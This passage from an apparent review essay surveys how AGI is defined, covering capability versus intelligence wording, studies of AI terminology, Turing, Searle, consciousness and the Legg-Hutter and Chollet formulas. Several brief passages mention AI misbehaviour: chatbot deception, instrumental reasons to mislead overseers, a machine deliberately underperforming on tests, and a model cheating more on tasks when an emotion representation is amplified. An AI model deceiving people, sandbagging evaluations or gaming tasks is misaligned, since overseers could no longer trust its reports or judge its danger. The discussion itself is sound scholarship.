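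CeSIA still uses the word "intelligence" and calls its choice "the capabilities approach to intelligence". It finds both OpenAI's definition and Legg and Hutter's too vague to measure, the second because it does not specify which goals count. Both definitions already avoid consciousness and understanding, so replacing "intelligence" with "capabilities" does little to address Krakovna's complaint about abstraction unless somebody also specifies the capabilities.

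### Replies to the post

One commenter on Krakovna's post thought "capabilities" makes the danger sound optional. If deception is called a capability, the commenter argued, people will ask why anyone would build an AI that is good at it. The commenter's answer was instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can give a system reasons to take the same steps, such as acquiring resources or misleading anyone who might stop it. A developer who trains an AI to succeed at open-ended tasks could therefore get a deceptive AI by accident. But the commenter thought "intelligence" fit this explanation better than "capabilities".

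Krakovna agreed that people might think capabilities are unrelated and that developers can choose to leave some out. But she thought it was relatively easy to explain why deception is a side effect of building language models that are useful to people and good at modelling the world. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already shown deception and manipulation. She also doubted that "intelligence" would be more persuasive. In her experience, people who think developers can avoid building deceptive systems, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, often reject instrumental convergence too.

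Other readers had simpler answers. One pointed out that an AI learning chess might learn to feint, because misleading an opponent is part of playing well. Another would tell doubters that several companies are openly trying to build AI that is good at everything, which includes deception. These answers are convincing for abilities that ordinary work also requires, but less so for specialised knowledge, such as how to grow a particular pathogen. A developer might be able to leave such knowledge out of training without making the model much less useful.

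Another commenter recommended using many phrases, including "intelligence", "capabilities", "cognitive ability" and "general problem-solving ability". "Cognitive ability" makes it clearer why these capabilities tend to occur together, and it excludes irrelevant ones, such as the strength of a robot's arm. Varying the wording can also expose confusion. Someone might accept that a superintelligence could escape human control but doubt that an excellent problem-solver could. They would then have to ask what else, besides problem-solving ability, they had imagined a superintelligence to have. This is good advice for conversation, but in a law or contract, using a second phrase for the same thing would invite a dispute about whether it meant something else.

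The case for "cognitive ability" is strongest if a single ability underlies the others. The reference entry *general intelligence* suggests that people have something like this. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', yet people can learn far more kinds of things. The entry therefore proposes that some set of factors in the human brain adds up to a central capability for learning.

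If AI has a similar central capability, the plural "capabilities" may distract people from the one that matters most. But psychology provides weaker evidence for such a capability than the shared term "general intelligence" suggests. IQ researchers use the term for a pattern in how people's test scores differ, which does not prove that each person has a single faculty behind their abilities. Krakovna's argument doesn't depend on there being a single faculty. She accepts that a system could have some of these capabilities without others, but expects them to develop together, probably because they all improve as models grow.

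### Is this only a change of word?

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Krakovna uses the same description to explain what general AI is capable of. To someone who uses "intelligence" in this sense, "superintelligence" and "superhuman capabilities" mean much the same thing, and replacing one with the other doesn't change any prediction about what AI will do.

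But many people do not use "intelligence" in this sense, and some reject arguments about risk because of the word. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on an investment firm's website, blames much of the worry about AI on a word with no technical meaning. It argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or test for its presence, and proposes discussing "hardness" instead, a concept from the mathematical study of computation. Some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, appear to be so hard that no program can solve every case efficiently, and a superintelligent machine would face the same limits.

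The complaint about definitions is much weaker when people discuss capabilities, because a tester doesn't need a theory of intelligence to check whether a system can find software flaws. The argument about hardness still applies, since it concerns what machines can do, but it is less reassuring than the essay suggests. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route, only a better one than its rivals have, and people have built weapons and won wars under the same mathematical limits. Debating which dangerous tasks are actually hard is more useful than debating the meaning of "intelligence".

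### Experiments on terms for AI

Krakovna cites her own experience as evidence that "capable" makes discussions clearer. Several experiments have tested how descriptions of AI affect people's judgements, but none of those discussed here compared "intelligence" with "capabilities".

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) showed each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions. The participants rated how much the system had human traits, such as intentions and emotions, and how competent it was. The table gives average ratings for five of the terms, on a scale from 1 to 5.

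| Term | Human-like | Competent |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Decision support system | 2.33 | 3.45 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Computer | 1.65 | 4.23 |

People rated a system called "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than one called a "computer program", but no more competent. This fits Krakovna's worry that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a human mind. The effect was modest, however, because even "artificial intelligence" scored below the midpoint of 3 for human traits. The term also made no significant difference to whether the same people thought the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

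In a second experiment by Langer and colleagues, 622 people read about a manager or a system that either assigned maintenance jobs or evaluated employees from recorded calls. The task affected trust more than the term used for the system. For evaluating employees, trust averaged 2.48 out of 7 when the system was called "artificial intelligence" and 3.67 when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model". For assigning jobs, "artificial intelligence" scored slightly higher, at 4.94 against 4.60.

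Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whole descriptions instead of names. They asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, one described in human terms and the other in plain terms. Asked which they would trust for their own use, people picked the product described in human terms 51 percent of the time, which is no clear preference. The closest test of "intelligence" used descriptions of products that know, believe or decide. These had an advantage in the first study but not in the second, which used such language for different products, so the advantage probably came from the products rather than the wording.

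Krakovna is more concerned with beliefs about danger than with trust in products. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 718 Americans for their views before and after reading several pages about AI. For example, one version described how language models "think", while another referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The results favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI, and were inconclusive on the other.

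Another 97 people read explicit warnings about AI disasters. They came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session can change some opinions. But even these warnings had no clear effect on fear of losing control, the belief that matters most to Krakovna's argument, so Hou and colleagues may have had little chance of detecting an effect of wording on it. They also tested only immediate reactions, whereas people hear AI described in human terms for years.

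*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI described as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening, while describing it as sentient did more to make people attribute a mind to it and show it moral concern. This gives some support to Krakovna's advice, since autonomy is closer than sentience to what a system can do. But people who read that an AI was sentient also tended to think it more autonomous, so a speaker cannot assume that an audience will keep the two ideas separate.

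The public may also understand established terms differently from researchers. In a 2023 survey of US adults, reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the median guess was that AGI would arrive in two years and human-level AI in five, excluding answers of "never". Many researchers use those two terms for the same thing. The median for superintelligence was also five years, although most definitions make it far more advanced than human-level AI. Someone warning the public about any of these systems would therefore have to describe what it could do.

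## What changes if a definition requires a human-like mind or consciousness?

Requiring a mind in the definition of general AI excludes only those systems that can do a wide range of tasks but lack the required kind of mind. Such a system could be as dangerous as one with a mind, so most safety researchers leave the requirement out. People who include it often want to answer a different question, such as whether machines can really think. Some also argue that a machine without a mind could never become that capable.

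### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and tried to replace it with a test based on a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

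The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks, because the only way to be sure is to be that person. In practice, people judge from answers, as when an examiner questions a student aloud to find out whether the student understands a subject or has learned it by heart. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could defend the wording of its sonnet under similar questioning. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but thought people could answer his question without solving the mystery.

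Turing's imitation game requires a machine to behave like a human, however it works inside. Turing admitted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason. A machine that was always fast and accurate would also give itself away, so he expected a machine built for the game to make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is wrong by 100. The game is a poor safety test because it rewards a machine for hiding superhuman abilities.

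### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle thought that a machine could give perfect answers and still understand nothing. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) has no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind, but rejects "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A reader can infer that he didn't eat it, and Schank's program could make the same kind of inference.

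Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call these symbols stories, questions and answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reduces the case to the claims that brains cause minds and that rules for arranging symbols do not give the symbols meaning.

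A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole, including the rules and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Searle's critics can insist that something in the man now understands Chinese even though he does not. Questioning the room cannot settle this, because both sides expect it to give the same answers.

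For the same reason, Searle's argument does not undermine a capability definition. By that standard, the room can answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker. If someone asked it how to disable a power station and the rules produced a correct answer, the plan would work even though nobody in the room had understood it. Searle also accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine and believed that another machine with the same causal powers could think too.

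### Understanding, bodies and life

Melanie Mitchell, who argued against Stuart Russell that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean, also objects more broadly to the usual idea of AGI. In *Science*, Mitchell (2024) argues that most cognitive scientists see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities, most of them adapted to a particular way of life, rather than as a single quantity that engineers could keep increasing. Important parts of human intelligence depend on having a body, having emotions and living among other people. Many researchers therefore doubt that anyone can separate the "cognitive" part and put it in a machine without a body.

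In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell says that cognitive scientists' idea of intelligence is "much broader than just solving tasks". But much of what she wants to include is itself a capability, such as learning from other people, coordinating with them and working out their intentions, so a capability definition can include it. Whether a machine needs a body or a social life to acquire these capabilities is a separate question, which engineers may be able to answer by experiment.

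Morris and colleagues do not require AGI to be able to do physical tasks, though they think this ability makes a system more general. They allow that experience of the physical world may turn out to be necessary for some cognitive tasks. They do require some abilities that people might associate with having a mind, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains that the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who co-wrote it, thinks properties of living things may be necessary for consciousness. An organism has to regulate its own body and stay alive, so it always has something at stake, and a computer program does not. Seth's claim is about consciousness, not intelligence. He associates consciousness with "being" and intelligence with "doing", and he is sceptical that evidence of one is evidence of the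 other. His view therefore allows for an extremely capable machine that feels nothing.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes the stronger claim that computation alone cannot reproduce human intelligence in every area of life, because people are mortal creatures with bodies and the world matters to them. But it concedes that language models can reason, translate and write, and that in many practical settings nobody can tell their work from a competent person's. A system that never matched human intelligence in every area could still do most of what worries safety researchers.

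### The case against requiring a mind

Morris and colleagues point out that current language models pass some versions of Turing's test, but they think the test often reveals more about how easy people are to fool than about the machine. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes disagreement about whether language models have passed and whether passing is a sign of intelligence. Morris and colleagues still agree with Turing that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it thinks. They consider the question about abilities much easier to answer and more important for judging a system's effects, so the first of their six principles for defining AGI is to focus on "capabilities, not processes".

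"Levels of AGI" objects to Searle's strong AI on practical grounds, because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine is conscious. It accepts that building a conscious machine might be one way to reach AGI.

Some theories tie consciousness to behaviour or computation, while others tie it to the physical structure of the machine, to being an organism, or to an organism's relationship with its surroundings. Chandaria and colleagues show how much this difference matters using a statistical model that combines 37 possible signs of consciousness with the user's confidence in each type of theory. The table gives the model's probability that each system is conscious. The inputs are illustrative, and the two rows for a language model represent an optimist's and a sceptic's readings of the same public evidence.

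| System | All theories weighted equally | Most weight on behaviour and computation | Most weight on organisms and their surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fly | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Language model, optimist's reading | 40% | 79% | 10% |
| Language model, sceptic's reading | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Thermostat | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even on the optimist's reading, the language model's score ranges from 10 to 79 percent, depending on which theories the user favours. If a law applied to AI only once it became conscious, two experts could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether the law applied. The fly scores higher than the language model in every column. That ranking may be right for deciding which of them can suffer, but it would be a terrible guide to their capabilities, such as the ability to break into a bank.

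Morris and colleagues say future definitions could include measures of process if interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, makes them usable. Such measures could also provide evidence of a capability without being part of the definition. For example, if a machine made mistakes on purpose, as Turing imagined, an ordinary test would underestimate it, but looking inside might reveal what it could do.

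Bostrom thought consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions, but he left it out of his definition of superintelligence because his book was about how superintelligence might come about and what it would lead to. A reliable test for consciousness would remove the practical objection from Morris and colleagues, but Bostrom's reason would still hold.

### Four possible systems

A system may be broadly capable, conscious, both, or neither. The consciousness definition in this table requires both broad capability and consciousness, since having experiences doesn't make a system good at a wide range of tasks.

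| System | Capability definition | Consciousness definition | Danger | Moral status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, not conscious | General AI | Not general AI | Potentially extreme | Probably none |
| Capable and conscious | General AI | General AI | Potentially extreme | Yes |
| Conscious, not capable | Not general AI | Not general AI | Usually low | Yes |
| Neither | Not general AI | Not general AI | Usually low | Probably none |

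The definitions disagree only about capable systems that are not conscious. Suppose an AI could do every job at a drug company but felt nothing. Under a definition that requires consciousness, safety rules for general AI would not apply to it, even though it could design a poison as well as any conscious chemist. Switching it off would probably not wrong anyone. This assumes that only conscious beings have moral status, which is a stronger claim than saying that all conscious beings have it.

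A lack of consciousness could even make a catastrophe worse. Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced future society in which nobody was conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If unconscious machines replaced humanity, nobody would be left to benefit from what they achieved.

A system that was both capable and conscious would count as general AI under either definition. Consciousness might affect what it wanted, since a machine that could suffer might sympathise with people or have a reason to resist them. But developers who learned that it was conscious would not know which to expect, so they would have to take the same precautions as with a system that was not conscious.

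A machine might have the experiences of a fly and few useful abilities. It would not count as general AI whether or not the definition required consciousness, yet people could wrong it, and a company might run millions of copies. Adding consciousness to the definition would therefore do nothing to protect such a machine.

A pocket calculator is neither broadly capable nor conscious, and it is harmless. A narrow program that could only design toxins would also be neither, but it could be dangerous. So even a definition of general AI based on capabilities can leave out dangerous systems.

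### Might general capability require consciousness?

Adding consciousness to a capability definition changes which systems count as general AI only if a system can be generally capable without being conscious. If general capability required consciousness, both definitions would cover the same systems, and the one based on capability alone would still be easier to apply.

The belief that general AI requires consciousness could still do harm. Someone who held it and was also sure that computers cannot be conscious would conclude that general AI is impossible and that nobody needs to prepare for it. The strength of the evidence for the belief therefore matters.

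Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, conclude that the two do go together, with some caveats. They rely on a distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, and access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning, speech and action. Their argument concerns only access consciousness, and it draws on three theories of what consciousness does:

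- Global workspace theory holds that specialised parts of the brain share selected information through a common space with limited room.
- Information generation theory holds that consciousness involves producing coherent experiences internally, as people do when they imagine something.
- Attention schema theory holds that the brain keeps a model of its own attention and uses it to adapt to new situations.

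Juliani and colleagues think a machine combining all three could perform "mental time travel", which means imagining itself taking part in past or future events. This would help it learn new skills from little experience, which is how they define intelligence. But they expect only that such a machine would function as if it were conscious, and they say that whether it felt anything might be "practically irrelevant".

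On balance, this supports capability definitions, because access consciousness, as they describe it, is a set of abilities that a tester can look for. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose testing for such abilities directly. They define awareness as the ability to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal, much as aviation experts speak of a crew's "situation awareness" without attributing experiences to the crew as a group. A tester could then compare the awareness of a swarm of firefighting drones with that of a medical image reader without deciding whether either is conscious.

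Chandaria and colleagues consider consciousness and intelligence independent in principle, but they find a large overlap between the signs of consciousness and the features that general intelligence seems to need. For example, a system in an unfamiliar situation has to notice that its approach is failing and try another. Monitoring its own thinking helps it do this, and some theories associate such monitoring with consciousness. They also discuss research that found internal representations of emotions in the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening the representation of desperation made the model more likely to cheat on its tasks, and strengthening the one for calm made it less likely to cheat.

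These representations may only reflect what the model learned from human writing about emotions. Chandaria and colleagues also warn that the whole overlap could be an artefact, because researchers worked out the signs of consciousness mainly by studying humans. Humans are both conscious and intelligent, so some of the signs may be signs of intelligence instead. Self-monitoring is useful to any general system, but having it doesn't prove that a system feels anything.

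*On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) concludes the opposite, that machines could do everything human cognition requires without having experiences. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a program that solves calculus problems better than most people, though few would call it conscious. The example shows that consciousness is unnecessary for a narrow skill, but the disagreement is about broad ones. Nobody has shown that experience is necessary for general capability, and progress so far gives little reason to count on a lack of experience to limit what machines can do.

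### Would a lack of understanding show up in tests?

Many critics expect a system without real understanding to fail when it meets something new. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, for instance, argues that people mistake the strong performance of language models for general intelligence. If the critics are right, a capability test with enough new problems will expose the failure. If a system keeps solving such problems, whatever it lacks is not making it less dangerous.

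In practice, it is hard to make sure that the problems are new. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that a test score always reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material. A system may fail because it lacks the ability or because it never encountered the subject, just as an intelligent adult can know nothing about a field. It may also pass because the answers were in its training data. Companies do not publish that data, so outsiders usually cannot check.

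This is a good objection to careless testing, but some decisions depend on the mixture of memorisation and capacity. A model that has memorised instructions for making a weapon is dangerous today, however little it understands. Capacity matters more for predicting what the system could do after a month of study. Memorisation also cannot explain every success, since AI systems have now solved open problems in mathematics, whose solutions were not available to include in the training data.

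The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of success without understanding, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. No one could build it, because even 100-word conversations with ten sensible choices for each word would number 10^100, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real machine that handles conversations nobody anticipated must work out its replies somehow, so a sufficiently varied test also rules out the crudest processes, such as looking up stored replies.

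A harder problem is that testers can try only a limited number of cases. Two systems might pass the same thousand tests, one because it has an accurate model of how a drug affects the body and the other because it has learned shortcuts that happen to work on those cases. The second might fail with the next patient. Interpretability research could improve predictions of what each system can do by showing how it reaches its answers. It helps to ask a narrow question, as *Machine understanding* (2026) recommends, treating understanding as a relation between a particular system and a particular target. Researchers can investigate whether a model understands what happens when a doctor doubles a dose, even if they never agree on whether it understands anything in Searle's sense.

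### Can the system be harmed?

Researchers cannot determine from a capability definition whether a system can be harmed, whatever tasks the definition lists. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) explains that philosophers widely regard consciousness as sufficient for moral status, because anyone who makes a conscious being suffer wrongs it. The essay cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called in 2021 for a worldwide halt, until at least 2050, to research that risks creating artificial consciousness. His proposal would need a separate threshold from the one for general AI, since a laboratory could create a conscious system long before a general one.

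Misjudging whether AI systems are conscious could do serious harm. Chandaria and colleagues warn that if people wrongly decide that the systems are not conscious, they might create huge numbers of suffering beings, because companies can copy the systems and run them at high speed. The opposite mistake might lead people to divert money and legal protection from humans and animals who need them.

Decisions about moral status can also affect safety. Testers sometimes deceive a model by presenting a test as a real situation to see how it behaves, and developers monitor models closely. If AI systems had political rights, the law might forbid both the deception and the monitoring. Developers would then know less about what their systems could do, which would make a capability definition harder to apply.

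## Can general ability be given an exact formula?

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes an exact formula for general ability. The formula gives a mathematical meaning to each part of the paper's verbal definition, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which summarises about 70 earlier definitions. Nobody can calculate the formula's value, however, and changing the programming language used to describe the world can reverse its ranking of two systems. A rival approach measures how efficiently a system learns, regardless of what it can already do.

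### How the formula works

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a dog or a program. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they cannot assume that every agent understands instructions, which is also why people train dogs with treats.

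In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a capable agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but it has to find out what earns reward in each environment.

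V is the total reward an agent can expect to collect in an environment. Which agent has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. An agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round has about 90 after 100 rounds, while an agent that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 a round has only 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by including only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so rewards have to shrink over time, and each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards.

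The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance, to make the range as wide as possible. This breadth counts against narrow systems such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still play well, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. The formula gives simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated rule that also fits gives 58.

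The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). To get the agent's score, multiply its V in each environment by that environment's weight and add up the results:

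universal intelligence = sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

| Complexity K | Weight | Specialist's V | Specialist's points | Generalist's V | Generalist's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
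| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| Total | | | 0.5 | | 0.525 |

The generalist scores only slightly higher, because the specialist's one environment carries more than half the total weight. A specialist in something complicated would do much worse. Legg and Hutter calculate that Deep Blue would score below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Deep Blue gains a lot in chess, but chess has so little weight that the basic program's small gains across a huge number of environments add up to more.

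This preference for simple environments can look excessive. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet the score depends almost entirely on the few that don't. Perfect success in an environment with a complexity of 100 adds less than one part in 10^30 to the score. Most of the tasks that worry safety researchers, such as engineering a virus or taking over a company's network, would probably need far longer descriptions than that. A system good at them would usually still score well, because it would be good at simple tasks too. But a narrow program that could only engineer viruses would score about as badly as Deep Blue.

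### What the formula leaves out

Legg and Hutter deliberately left the agent's inner workings out of their measure. Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible conversation. If a machine like that did well in a wide range of environments, it would get a high score, and Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether it used a clever method or an absurdly large table. They give Searle a similar answer. For their purpose, understanding matters only if it makes a measurable difference to performance, in which case the score already reflects it. They take the same view of consciousness, emotion and creativity, without denying that these exist.

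The formula also leaves out how much computing power the agent uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but a forecaster would also need to know how much computing power a system needs, because a highly capable system that used a city's electricity to answer one question might change very little.

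A more serious omission for a definition of general AI is that the formula doesn't specify what score counts as general. Most definitions that safety researchers use refer to the human level, but nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans may not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses.

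### The choice of programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Suppose the three environments have complexities of 1, 3 and 4 in a second language. Their weights become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.0625. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist falls to 0.6 × 0.6875 = 0.4125. The specialist now leads, although both agents earn the same reward in each environment as before.

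Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That hardly matters for a very long string. But because the weights are powers of 2, a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the languages were simple, and still described their measure as one that "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

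Eight years later, Hutter helped show that this was too optimistic. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the score is "entirely subjective" unless somebody finds a principled way to choose the language. Their proof concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. AIXI does so when the same language defines both the agent and the score, but if the score uses a different language, AIXI's result can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

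Suppose that in one environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. In some languages, this environment has such a short description that it carries 99.9 percent of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Similarly, for almost any program, even one that does nothing, some language gives it a very high score.

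Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident, but "natural" is hard to define. One researcher tried to favour languages that other languages can easily imitate, but the calculation had no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only languages with a short translation into some standard language, but someone must still choose the standard. When two agents are close, even a language that isn't contrived can change their ranking. The toy case needs only one extra bit for each of two environments.

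### Why nobody can calculate the score

Even with an agreed language, no program can calculate K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all. A search can find a shorter description, but it usually can't prove that this one is the shortest.

Legg and Hutter still considered their definition useful, because a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would allow a shorter description, but nobody can check for every pattern, so in practice they run many statistical tests. Similarly, a tester could generate a sample of environments, measure an agent's performance in each, and weight the results by program length. Replacing K with a version that also counts a program's running time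 would make the calculation possible.

The C-Test, from the late 1990s, uses such a version of K to grade puzzles. One puzzle is to find the next letter in "a, d, g, j" (m), which has a complexity of 9. A harder one is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (g), which has a complexity of 12. People have taken the test, with sensible results. But Legg and Hutter consider it essential to act on the world and see what happens, and letter puzzles don't require that. Each step that makes the measure usable also requires researchers to choose what to test, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

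### Doing tasks and achieving goals

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a report on how AGI might threaten humanity, the safety researcher Richard Ngo describes intelligence as "the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks", a definition he attributed to Legg. In 2021 a reader called Linch objected in the comments that Legg's definition refers to achieving goals, which is different. For example, a child who is good at pattern puzzles but can't be bothered to finish them has the ability but doesn't achieve the goal.

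Ngo replied that he had only tried to make the definition easier to follow. In the formula, the environment includes the reward, so each environment already amounts to a task. The environment also includes the agent's body, since the agent only sends instructions. Ngo added the word "cognitive" so that readers would not think a stronger agent was more intelligent.

This reply explains the wording, but the child is still a problem for the formula, because an agent that could earn a reward but doesn't try gets no points. Suppose the generalist in the toy case refuses to act in the third environment. Its score falls from 0.525 to 0.45, below the specialist's, though it can do everything it could before. If the third environment were a test of hacking, a tester who relied on the score would underestimate the danger. Ngo's wording is better for safety purposes, as long as "ability" means what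 the system could do if it tried. The formula then gives only a lower limit on ability, unless the tester knows the agent is doing its best.

Linch's more general complaint was that the formula makes intelligence helpful by definition. For example, people might trust an agent more if it could prove that it was not very clever, and it might then achieve more than a cleverer one. Linch thought that whether intelligence usually leads to success should be an empirical question. Ngo agreed that a definition based on mental processes, such as planning and abstraction, would be more useful for thinking about AGI. He thought defining intelligence by behaviour had been a good start when many researchers were reluctant to discuss AGI at all, but that they could now do better.

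In AXRP's podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo defines AGI as AI that roughly matches people at many different kinds of task "because it's got this thing called general intelligence". He had not yet found a better definition, and he admits that this one is not very precise because nobody really understands what general intelligence is. But the first part defines AGI by its capabilities, so testers can use it without first understanding the process that the second part refers to.

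### Learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must be intelligent, because they had to learn the game with abilities that work for many other things. A chess program may have no such abilities, and the intelligence behind it belongs to its programmers.

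For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula takes account of four things:

- Scope is the range of tasks over which someone is measuring the system.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far those tasks go beyond what the system has already met.
- Priors are the knowledge and tendencies that it starts with.
- Experience is the information it receives while learning.

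Juliani and colleagues summarise the formula as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 100 hands and the other after a million. On this measure the first is far more intelligent, despite their equal skill.

Legg and Hutter's formula favors fast learning to some extent, because an agent that learns quickly starts getting rewards sooner. But an agent that already knows the answers starts even sooner. Block's look-up machine could therefore score very high on their formula and very low on Chollet's, since all its skill comes from what its builders stored in it.

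In 1995, the AGI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability of a system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chollet's formula mainly concerns information, whereas Wang's definition also includes limits on resources such as computing power. Legg and Hutter consider such limits "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition. They are superfluous if every possible machine has them, and wrong if a new kind of computer could escape them, since nobody would call that computer unintelligent for lacking them. Wang's definition describes actual machines better than AIXI does, because AIXI needs unlimited computing power and so could never exist. But Wang's definition gives no way to calculate how well a system has adapted.

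Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, uses the mathematics of program length, so its exact quantities cannot be computed either. A tester would also need to know how much a system had learned before the test, and a language model has already learned from a large part of the internet. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's ideas, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it.

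### ARC-AGI-3

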